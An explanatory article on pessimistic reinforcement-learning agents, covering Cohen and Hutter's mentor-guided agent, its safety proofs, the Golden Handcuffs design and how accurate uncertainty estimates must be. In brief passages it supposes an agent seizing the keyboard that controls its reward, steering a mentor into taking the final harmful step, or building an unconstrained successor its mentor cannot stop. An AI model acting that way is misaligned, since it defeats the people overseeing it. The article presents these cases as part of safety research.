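# Building Pessimistic Agents: Why They Need Reliable Uncertainty Estimates and How Well Deep Learning Supplies Them

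## What is a pessimistic agent?

A pessimistic agent is a program that rates each course of action by its result in the worst world the evidence still allows. It keeps several possible models of its environment, excludes those that experience has made too improbable, and chooses the course of action that does best under the least favourable model left. An action with familiar consequences scores about the same under all the remaining models. The scores for an untried action can differ widely, and because only the lowest counts, the agent will usually avoid it.

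Researchers want this behaviour in machines that will face situations nobody planned for. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the problem that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complicated world. If designers could, they could program an agent to avoid them all. A pessimistic agent doesn't need the list, but it does need a good estimate of how much it doesn't know. In most modern systems, that estimate has to come from a deep neural network, a many-layered function whose parameters are fitted to data during training.

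### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. An agent that runs a greenhouse, for example, takes an *action* at each step, such as opening a vent or changing the plant feed. It then receives an *observation*, perhaps a thermometer reading, and a *reward*, in this case a number between 0 and 1 that rates the condition of the plants. A *policy* is a rule, such as "open the vent above 28 degrees", that maps a situation or the whole history so far to an action or a distribution over actions. A *world-model* predicts observations and rewards from the past history and the chosen action. For example, it might predict that opening the vent on a mild day will cool the greenhouse by two degrees and bring a reward of 0.6.

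The *value* of a policy under a world-model is the expected discounted sum of future rewards. Discounting shrinks a reward by a factor γ, somewhat below 1, for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two days away counts as 0.81. Cohen and Hutter also multiply the sum by 1 − γ:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here π is the policy and ν is the world-model. With the extra factor, values stay between 0 and 1, and a steady reward of 0.6 has a value of 0.6.

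The agent does not know which world-model is true, so it starts with a probability for each. After every observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each model's probability by the probability that model assigned to the observation, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. Suppose models A and B start at 0.5 each, and a soil test gives a result to which A had assigned probability 0.9 and B 0.1. The posterior is then 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

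*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, if nobody knows whether a new feed poisons tomatoes, a trial on a few plants would help them find out. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the outcome that more data would not remove, as with the next roll of a fair die.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the greenhouse program is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the nights it gives a 90% chance of staying above freezing will do so. Calibration can fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in use. If the program's data covers ten mild winters with no hard frost, a hard frost is *out-of-distribution*, and good calibration on mild nights is no evidence of good calibration on freezing ones. In *Learning to Be Cautious*,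 Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) argue that agents should learn caution because designers generally cannot foresee every situation, or which behaviour would be safest in it. The later journal version, *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025), concentrates on what an agent does when it first meets an unfamiliar situation after training, before it can adapt.

### One new action and two models

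Suppose the greenhouse's usual feed gives a reward of 0.6 under every model. A new feed gives 1 under model A, where the plants thrive on it, and 0 under model B, where it kills them. After the soil test, the posterior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. An ordinary agent maximises expected value, so it scores the new feed at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This is more than 0.6, so the agent switches to the new feed.

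Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent first draws up a set of plausible models. It ranks the models by posterior probability and adds them from the top until their total strictly exceeds a number β, the *pessimism level*, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. Then it follows the policy

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the plausible set. In words, it takes each policy's lowest value over the set and picks the policy for which that lowest value is highest.

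At β = 0.85, the set contains only model A, because A's posterior weight of 0.9 exceeds 0.85. The worst case for the new feed is then 1, so the agent switches, as the ordinary agent did. At β = 0.95, A's weight is too small, so the set must also include model B. The worst case for the new feed is now 0, and the agent stays with the old feed. It would stay even if the old feed's reward were only 0.05, because with B in the set the possible reward of 1 doesn't affect the decision. If the posterior is right, this caution lowers the expected reward by 0.3. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on whether a reward of 0 means a poor week or the loss of the greenhouse.

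Now suppose the agent's learned posterior is wrong and gives model B a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. A simple mistake could cause an error of about this size. If the agent counted the one soil test twice, as if it were two independent tests, the odds on A would rise from 9:1 to 81:1, leaving B with a probability of about 0.012. Model A would then have a probability of about 0.99, which exceeds 0.95, so the agent with β = 0.95 would take the new feed. Its decision rule and pessimism level would be the same as before, but its protection depended entirely on giving B a probability of 0.1.

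For any β above one half, an agent with these two models avoids the new feed exactly when it gives B a probability of at least 1 − β. A designer could restore its caution by raising β to 0.99, but would have a reason to choose that value only if they already knew that the posterior was off by a factor of ten. If the agent instead gives B too much probability, it gets less reward but the plants survive.

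Programs built on neural networks seldom keep an explicit list of models with a probability for each. They commonly use an *ensemble* instead, which is several networks trained on the same task, and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. In a controller, the networks may predict the next sensor reading. In a system that writes text, they often predict how people would rate the output, and a network trained to do this is called a *reward model*. Many programs built on neural networks also replace the minimum over models with a *lower confidence bound*, an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

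This method has the same weakness. With B at 0.1, the new feed has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its lower bound (the mean minus two standard deviations) is 0.3, and the agent chooses the old feed. With B wrongly at 0.01, the mean is 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the lower bound is about 0.79, so the agent chooses the new feed.

Lower confidence bounds also show why caution can help even when nothing is dangerous. Suppose the greenhouse has records of twenty feeds, some with hundreds of trials and some with two. A feed with two trials may have a perfect average by luck, and an agent that picks the highest average will choose it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that picking the highest lower bound instead limits the agent's loss. The chosen feed's true mean is at least as high as its lower bound, which is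 at least as high as the best feed's lower bound. So the agent loses at most the gap between the best feed's true mean and that feed's lower bound, however little it knows about the others. This argument requires every bound to hold, so it too depends on the uncertainty estimate.

### Optimism and risk aversion

Most theory of learning by trial and error recommends optimism instead. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe an agent that takes a finite list of possible environments, assumes it is in the one where it could get the most reward, and acts accordingly until an observation contradicts that assumption. It then removes every environment the observation rules out and picks the most favourable of the rest. The proof that this works is short for environments without randomness. Every contradiction removes at least one environment, so the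 contradictions must eventually stop. From then on, the agent gets the reward predicted for the environment it assumes. This is at least as much as it could get in the true environment, which was on the list all along.

In the greenhouse, an optimistic agent assumes model A and tries the new feed. If B is true, the new feed kills all the plants. The agent learns that A is false and goes back to the old feed, but it has no plants left to feed. The theorem still holds because it compares the agent with the best policy available from the position the agent has reached by then.

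Much of reinforcement learning assumes an *ergodic* environment, one where every state remains reachable from every other, so an agent can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and considers agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless the true environment offers near-perfect reward forever, the agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that no action it takes could cause destruction.

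Their remedy is to leave exploration to a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy that can choose actions for the agent. The agent is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to learn more. It measures the expected learning by the *KL divergence*, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another, between its posterior after exploring and its current posterior.

Cohen and Hutter say that Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent directly inspired their pessimistic one, which takes a minimum where the optimistic agent takes a maximum. Optimism encourages exploration, while pessimism discourages novelty. Jiang and Xie describe this contrast in terms of data. Optimism leads an agent away from the situations in its records, while pessimism keeps it among them. A designer can also use both at once. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models*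 (2025) computes an optimistic and a pessimistic bound from one set of models and steers exploration towards regions that are uncertain or promising.

Risk aversion is easier to confuse with pessimism. Suppose long records had established that the new feed gives a reward of 1 on nine days in ten and 0 on the tenth, at random. Only one world-model then describes the feed, and the feed's value under it is 0.9, so a pessimistic agent will use the feed at any β. The agent takes the worst case across models but the ordinary average within each model. A risk-averse agent might well refuse the feed, for instance if it penalizes variance in its rewards. Random one-in-ten failures average out over time, giving about ten bad days in a hundred. A one-in-ten chance that the feed is poison does not average out, because either all hundred days are bad or none are.

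This distinction has several names. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) follows decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses "inherent uncertainty" and "parameter uncertainty". The two are less separate mathematically than these names suggest. García and Fernández cite a 2012 result by Osogami that maximising one standard risk-averse objective, based on an exponential of the total reward, is equivalent to solving a worst-case problem over models.

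### From worst outcomes to worst models

The early work on worst cases in reinforcement learning was about outcomes. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, altered Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action a in each state s. After a reward r and a move to state s′, Heger's version applies the update

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

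so an estimate can fall but never rise. Heger's illustration, which García and Fernández reproduce, compares a policy that earns 311 on average with one that earns 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. The worst result of the higher earner is 44. The other has a worst result of 310, and the worst-case rule prefers it.

This rule deals with chance and gives little protection against novelty. Its estimates can only fall, so they have to start high, and an action keeps its inflated estimate until the agent tries it and gets a bad result.

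García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 in a simulated cliff world with random transitions and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett's own variant used an adjustable weighted average of the values of the worst and best available next actions. With equal weights, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's algorithm, but it sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's did not. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), also called the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Under this criterion, one terrible but almost impossible event can determine every decision. To avoid this, Heger had already suggested in 1994 ignoring returns below a chosen probability. Cohen and Hutter's β similarly excludes improbable models, instead of improbable outcomes.

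Operations researchers moved from worst-case outcomes to worst-case models. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Planners usually estimate its transition probabilities from data and then treat the estimates as exact. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, instead give each state and action a set of possible transition probabilities and look for the policy with the best expected reward under the worst member of the set. Iyengar proves that the usual step-by-step calculation still works if the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. Nilim and El Ghaoui find that, for well-chosen sets, robustness requires practically no extra computing. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much better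 worst-case expected travel time even with a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) came closer to the plausible set of a pessimistic agent. It uses past observations to build a region that contains the true parameters with a probability chosen in advance.

Cohen and Hutter object that these methods need approximately correct transition probabilities everywhere, and that estimating them requires someone to have already visited the failure states the robust policy is meant to avoid. Their own agent allows world-models that depend on the entire history, in which the same state may never recur. It makes up for its reluctance to explore by calling on a mentor. They prove that, under stated assumptions, it probably never causes an *unprecedented event*, one that has not yet happened in its history.

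Cohen gave a less formal argument in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). An advanced agent might hold one hypothesis that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. If the agent gives enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis, it has a reason to seize control of the keyboard. But if the plausible set also contains the operator hypothesis, the worst case of that plan is bad because the operators would be unhappy, while ordinary helpful work scores well under both hypotheses.

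In the same year, pessimism became a theme in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a learner derives a policy from a fixed dataset without trying new actions. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) says the learner should act as if the world were as bad as it could plausibly be given the data. The motive was mostly statistical. A learner that cannot test its guesses will favour actions whose value it has overestimated, and without a mentor or further data, it cannot discover the mistake before someone uses the policy.

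## What does the ideal pessimistic agent guarantee, and why can it not be run?

The agent that Cohen and Hutter defined in 2020 can always call on a mentor, so it can learn about actions it would never try by itself. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help shrinks to zero. They also prove that it probably never causes an unprecedented event. The proofs hold even when there are traps, situations that no later action can undo. But the agent needs a posterior over an infinite set of world-models, which no computer can calculate exactly.

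### One step of the agent

The agent starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$ for every world-model ν in a set $\mathcal{M}$. The set can be infinite, provided its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent also has a second prior over *mentor-models*, which are policies the mentor might be following. At every time step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights of the world-models by Bayes' rule. It updates the mentor-models only if the mentor chose the last action.
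2. It forms the plausible set, the most probable world-models with a total weight above β.
3. It finds the policy with the highest minimum value over that set. This minimum is the *pessimistic value*, Y.
4. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and works out the value X of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
5. It draws a random number Z greater than 0, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy from step 3.

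Suppose the greenhouse agent's best cautious policy has a pessimistic value of 0.6. The agent draws a mentor-model in which the mentor prunes the plants in an unfamiliar way, and a world-model in which this pruning is worth 0.8. It then asks for help if Z is below 0.2, the difference between the two values, which happens one time in ten. If the pruning had been worth only 0.55, the agent would not have asked.

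Statisticians call the random draw in step 4 Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who described the idea in 1933. It brings some optimism back into the agent. A hypothesis that an untried action would turn out well can lead the agent to call the mentor, but not to try the action itself.

The rule for Y = 0 covers the case where every policy earns nothing under some plausible model. To ensure this happens only finitely often, the designers must keep all actual rewards above some small positive number. Cohen noted in the forum post about the agent that if they didn't, the safety result would still hold and only the performance results would fail.

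### Catching up with the mentor

Write μ for the true environment, $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy and $h_{<t}$ for the history before step t. The performance result is

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^{m}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

In words, the agent's own policy eventually becomes worth at least as much as the mentor's, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

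The proof starts from the fact that, as data accumulates, each model either loses its weight or comes to correctly predict the consequences of what the agent actually does. Eventually every model in the plausible set predicts these correctly, though the models may still differ about things the agent never does. Now suppose the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed amount. The draws in step 4 would keep producing values of X well above Y, so the agent would keep asking the mentor. The plausible models would then come to predict the results of the mentor's actions, and the agent would find the mentor's policy better even in the worst case and adopt it. Cohen and Hutter make this precise by showing that any remaining advantage must lie further and further in the future, until discounting makes it negligible.

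The probability of asking therefore goes to 0, but the agent may never stop asking questions. If the probability fell like 1/t, for instance, the total number of questions would still grow without limit.

The result compares the two policies from the same history. If the agent had already flooded the greenhouse, both policies would have little value and the inequality would still hold. For this reason, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a later paper on agents with mentors, classifies the result as a guarantee relative to earlier errors.

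The result also gives no time by which it must hold. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but traps rule out any general bound on regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. For example, an agent might face two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Whatever the agent does, it will probably do badly in at least one version of this world, and no later learning helps. Even without a trap, learning can be extremely slow. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) recall an example from the 2020 paper in which an agent's confidence that *all* future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function.

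### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety result has no such delay, because it covers every step from the first. An event E is a set of possible histories, each ending with an action, and E happens when the latest action completes one of them. In the greenhouse, E might be "the main water valve opens while the floor drain is shut". Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it. It is enough that some program could check for E within a limited time. Cohen and Hutter prove that

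$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is a positive number that depends on E. The result doesn't cover actions the mentor chooses.

The proof uses a modified copy of the true environment μ, called $\mu_E$, which behaves like μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. A program for $\mu_E$ runs the program for μ, checks at every step whether E has just happened, and if so sets the reward to 0 from then on. If the set $\mathcal{M}$ contains every model that runs within certain limits of time and memory, and running this check at every step stays within those limits, then $\mu_E$ is in $\mathcal{M}$ too. It therefore has some prior weight, and $c_E$ is the ratio of that weight to the prior weight of μ.

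Until E happens, the twin and the truth give the same probability to every observation. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor each time, so their ratio stays at $c_E$.

Misleading data can lower the weight of the truth, but the probability that the weight ever drops to 1/c of its starting value or less is at most 1/c. This is because the reciprocal of the weight behaves like the price of a share in a fair market, with an expected change of zero at each step. If the price rose a hundredfold more than one time in a hundred, someone could make a profit on average by buying the share and selling only after such a rise, which is impossible in a fair market.

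If the twin's posterior weight exceeds 1 − β, the plausible set must contain it, because all the other models together weigh less than β. Any policy about to cause E then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent follows another policy if one has a positive worst-case value; otherwise Y = 0 and the mentor takes over. The agent can cause E only if the true model's posterior weight has fallen to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below, and the share-price argument limits the probability of that to the fraction in the theorem.

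E must happen at the moment of an action, but many disasters happen some time after the action that causes them. Cohen pointed out in the forum post that "taking an action that will probably lead to a flood" is also an event, and it happens at once. Recognising that event may take much more computing than recognising a flood, so a set of models that protects against floods that happen at once may not protect against actions that will probably lead to one later.

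### How close to 1 must β be?

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 1/2, the twin is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then

$$1-\beta = 0.01 \times 2^{-10}\times \tfrac12 \approx 4.9\times 10^{-6}$$

so β must be about 0.999995. The twin's own starting weight is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, a hundred times larger than this threshold. The extra factor of a hundred allows for misleading data.

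A prior weight of 1/2 for the truth is generous when there are infinitely many candidates. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could choose all the actions for an initial period. The posterior would then become the new prior, and it could give the truth a large weight. This doesn't help with $c_E$, because no data can distinguish the twin from the truth until E happens, so the ratio of their weights depends entirely on the original prior.

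Ebtekar and Cohen use a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program. Under such a prior, $c_E = 2^{-10}$ means that describing E and the switch to zero reward takes only ten extra bits. Few events could be that simple, because all the twins share the half of the prior that does not belong to the truth, and at most 1,024 of them can have a weight of 1/2,048. For a catastrophe that takes 100 extra bits to describe, which is less than a short sentence, 1 − β would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³³.

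So an approximate agent must keep track of models that have tiny weights and that past data can neither confirm nor refute. An ensemble of ten networks is poorly suited to this. If its members were perfect random draws from the posterior in the first example, the chance that at least one was the twin would be about 0.5%. If each network counts for a tenth of the posterior, any β of 0.9 or more requires all ten, so raising β from 0.9 to 0.999995 changes nothing. Cohen has suggested replacing the list of models with an adversary, a second program that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past data but in which the plan turns out badly. The adversary has to find only one such model, but it must still determine whether that model is probable enough to count.

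### Would such an agent be useful?

The twin argument applies to any event that is simple enough, good or bad. If the humidity has never gone above 80%, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the decision to exceed that level to the mentor, even if the plants would benefit. Some new events happen whatever the agent does. At step 1,000, for instance, there may still be a plausible model in which all rewards stop at step 1,000. Every policy then has a worst case of 0, and the agent has to ask the mentor.

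Cohen acknowledged this problem in the forum post. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and Cohen was unsure how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for people to be confident it is safe. Rohin Shah, summarising the work for the Alignment Newsletter in a comment on the post, wrote that such an agent might always defer to its mentor and so be useless. Shah compared it with *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. In both cases it is unclear whether a rule that contains no information about human values can exclude every catastrophe and still leave a capable agent.

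The theorem shows that the probability of asking goes to 0 for every β below 1, which rules out permanent deferral. But it doesn't bound how long this takes, so the agent could still defer for longer than anyone would run it.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would do better than this. Roughly speaking, an agent with β = 0.99 should act on any regularity that its observations make more than 99% certain. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people miss such patterns "very often". For example, a greenhouse agent might notice that leaf mould always follows two damp nights, a pattern that a busy gardener had overlooked. The argument is plausible at 99%, but the safety bound in the example above required 99.9995%, and fewer useful patterns are that certain.

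These figures come from a bound that has to hold for every event of a given simplicity, and preventing a particular danger may take much less pessimism. Cohen thought that a much lower β would stop the agent from seizing the keyboard that controls its reward. For that, the plausible set would only have to include the hypothesis that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, which could easily have a substantial weight.

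### What the agent takes from its mentor

The safety theorem implies that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take. This assumes that a program can check in time whether the mentor would ever take the action. Cohen and Hutter found a simple example in which the agent still does not become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approaches 1.

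The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. The agent's policy must eventually be worth at least that much from every point onwards. If the agent copied the coin, its rewards would dip below that level after every run of tails, so it has to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that it does so with probability 1, for any β. An observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads will eventually become 99% certain of it from watching the agent, but would probably never become that certain from watching the mentor.

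This shows that a pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor by taking the mentor's better actions more often. It also shows a gap in the protection. The observer's verdict is an unprecedented event, so if β is high enough, the agent's action will almost certainly not be the one that triggers it. But the verdict is certain to come, so the mentor almost always makes the deciding toss, after the agent's choices have brought the tally close to a verdict. In the greenhouse, an agent could similarly fill a tank almost to the brim through steps that each have a precedent, then ask the mentor to act, and the mentor's usual watering routine would make it overflow. Ebtekar and Cohen make the related point that researchers must study how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe while inheriting the results of other policies' actions.

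The theorem also doesn't protect against the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor once opens the valve with the drain shut, that event has a precedent. If rewards then continue, the twin for that event is refuted, and the agent may open the valve too. However, the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with systems in which a human watches and intervenes. A person may fail to spot a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never have carried it out themselves.

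### If the true world is not on the list

All of these results assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is in $\mathcal{M}$. If it isn't, w(μ) is 0 and the safety bound gives no protection. Cohen and Hutter note that $\mathcal{M}$ could be the set of all semicomputable world-models, which covers roughly everything that a program with access to random numbers could simulate. The assumption is then almost harmless, but no machine can search such a set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that any set small enough to use will leave out the true environment, because the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. An agent that runs thousands of world-models could hardly fit a full simulation of itself into one of them.

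If the true model is not on its list, a Bayesian agent can become certain of something false. Suppose the greenhouse agent has only two models, which it initially considers equally likely. Frost comes at random on 10% of nights in one model and 30% in the other. In reality, there is no frost all autumn and then frost almost every night in winter. Each frost-free night multiplies the odds on the milder model by 0.9/0.7. After sixty such nights, the harsher model has a weight of about 3 in 10 million, so even an agent with β = 0.999995 excludes it. The agent then enters winter relying only on the milder model, although the harsher one would be closer to the truth.

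One of the main purposes of *infra-Bayesianism*, according to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* by Diffractor and Vanessa, is to do without realizability. Vanessa Kosoy, the second author, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the real world is too complex for any of a learner's hypotheses to describe, and that virtually all reinforcement learning theory had assumed otherwise. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. For example, "Frost comes on between 5% and 95% of nights, in any pattern" is correct if the real weather falls anywhere within that set. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected value under the worst distribution in the set.

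This looks much like Cohen and Hutter's rule, but their agent uses the worst case to avoid traps, assuming that the truth is among its models, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent uses it to get a guaranteed minimum from incomplete descriptions.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In an environment with uncertainty to which it had no grounds for assigning probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents. Their method so far handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no state that carries over from one decision to the next, which excludes a greenhouse, where today's watering affects next week's plants. The designers must also choose sets wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough for the guaranteed minimum to be useful.

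### What the calculation would cost

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent to any chosen accuracy. It first finds the plausible set. Rescaling the weights to sum to one requires their total, which has infinitely many terms, so the algorithm goes through the models in order of prior weight until the unchecked ones can no longer affect the answer.

The algorithm may have to check a very large number of models before it reaches that point. Suppose the observations include a hundred fair coin tosses. Even the true model gave that exact sequence a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while some unchecked model might have predicted it perfectly. So the algorithm cannot stop until the combined prior weight of all unchecked models is below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and every further toss halves this threshold.

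The second task is planning. The algorithm goes through every possible future until discounting makes the rest negligible. With γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, that is 44 steps. With two actions and ten possible combinations of observation and reward, there are 20⁴⁴ futures, or about 10⁵⁷, and the algorithm has to consider them under every plausible model. It also takes the minimum over models afresh at each step, so the worst model can change along the way. This may make the agent more cautious than its definition requires.

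Cohen and Hutter did not intend the ideal agent to be run. They hoped that workable approximations would keep its good properties, and that pessimistic agents would improve whenever someone found a better way to approximate Bayesian reasoning.

### Golden handcuffs

Six years later, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler design that doesn't use the plausible set. Their agent maximises ordinary expected value over all its models, but the models allow rewards as low as −L, for some large number L, even though real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects more of the same, so trying something new offers little gain and might bring a reward of −L. If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

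If the agent assigns probability p to a permanent reward of −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so the mentor is sure to take over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, the mentor is sure to take over when p is at least one in a thousand. L therefore has much the same effect as β, and it relies on the same small probabilities.

The new design has stronger guarantees. It can learn from several mentors, and at step t it starts a period of following one of them with probability $t^{-1/3}$. In the first T steps, the expected number at which it falls clearly short of the best mentor grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. The agent is never the first to cause E provided that

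$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. The prior weight of the true environment no longer appears, and neither does a failure probability.

Ebtekar and Cohen also put a number on how often safety requires a mentor. The expected number of steps at which the agent's value falls to −1 or below is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

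With L = 1,999, γ = 0.9 and w(μ) = 1/2, the limit is about 14,000 steps. For a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to recognise, L must be around 10³⁰ even if C is zero, so the limit exceeds 10³⁰ steps and gives no practical assurance that the agent will ever work alone. The true number could be far smaller, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether safety and performance can be workably balanced.

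The agent is still not computable, it still needs the truth to be among its models, and it still depends on mentors who never do anything catastrophic. It also avoids harmless novelties, including any good result that would take more skill than its mentors have. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. For a computable approximation, they look to deep networks, citing recent work that attributes these networks' success to how well they approximate the ideal Bayesian predictor.

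Whether a network can supply the small probabilities these agents need is a separate question. Cohen's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), presents the 2020 agent alongside the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.). According to its abstract, both "demand more efficient algorithms for high-quality uncertainty quantification". Cohen contributed a faster version of the Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points in the standard method, but only slightly faster than the number itself in Cohen's version.

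## How accurate must the uncertainty estimates be?

Uncertainty estimates that are accurate enough for a forecaster can still lead an agent to choose badly. A forecaster answers the questions it is given, so its overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. An agent compares many actions and takes the one with the highest score. That action may be good, or its score may just be a large overestimate. The more actions the agent compares, the larger the largest overestimate is likely to be.

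*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the true value of the chosen option falls below its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. In an example from the paper, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. A *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recomputed some of the paper's simulations and still found that the shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart.

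Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it in learned policies. Optimisation can systematically exploit a model's remaining errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

### A thousand untested actions

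Suppose an agent can choose among a thousand untested greenhouse feed mixtures and one tested mixture. The untested mixtures all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these estimates will be about 3.2. The tested mixture has a true value of 0.5, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the agent goes by the estimates alone, it will almost certainly choose an untested mixture.

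Suppose the agent now subtracts 3.5 standard deviations from every estimate. The best untested action typically drops to 3.24 − 3.5 = −0.26, while the tested one drops to 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, so the agent picks the tested action. This happens in about 87% of such problems. In the rest, one of the thousand errors is too large for the penalty to cancel.

If all the reported uncertainties are half the true ones, the penalties are halved too. The best untested action then scores 3.24 − 1.75 = 1.49 and the tested one 0.5 − 0.175 = 0.325, so the agent picks an untested action almost every time. Yet the same estimates might pass as mediocre forecasts, because for an action picked at random, the stated 95% interval would contain the true value 67% of the time. In the typical case, the tested action and the best untested one already score the same when the reported uncertainties are 13% too small.

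Accurate uncertainty estimates don't help either if the agent subtracts too few standard deviations. If it subtracted two, the best untested action would score 1.24 and the tested one 0.3, so the agent would still choose the untested action.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. Suppose the agent knows that true values are distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Bayes' rule then shrinks the estimate of 3.24 to 0.27 and the tested action's 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent picks the tested action without any worst-case reasoning. But the amount of shrinkage depends on the reported noise. If the noise is reported at half its true size, the estimates shrink only to 0.86 and 0.49, and the agent again picks an untested action.

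### Pessimistic value iteration

When an agent plans several steps ahead, an error about a later step also distorts its value estimates for earlier steps. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, worked out what condition a penalty must satisfy in this case. Their agent uses a fixed dataset to learn a task of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Value here means the expected undiscounted sum of the remaining rewards.

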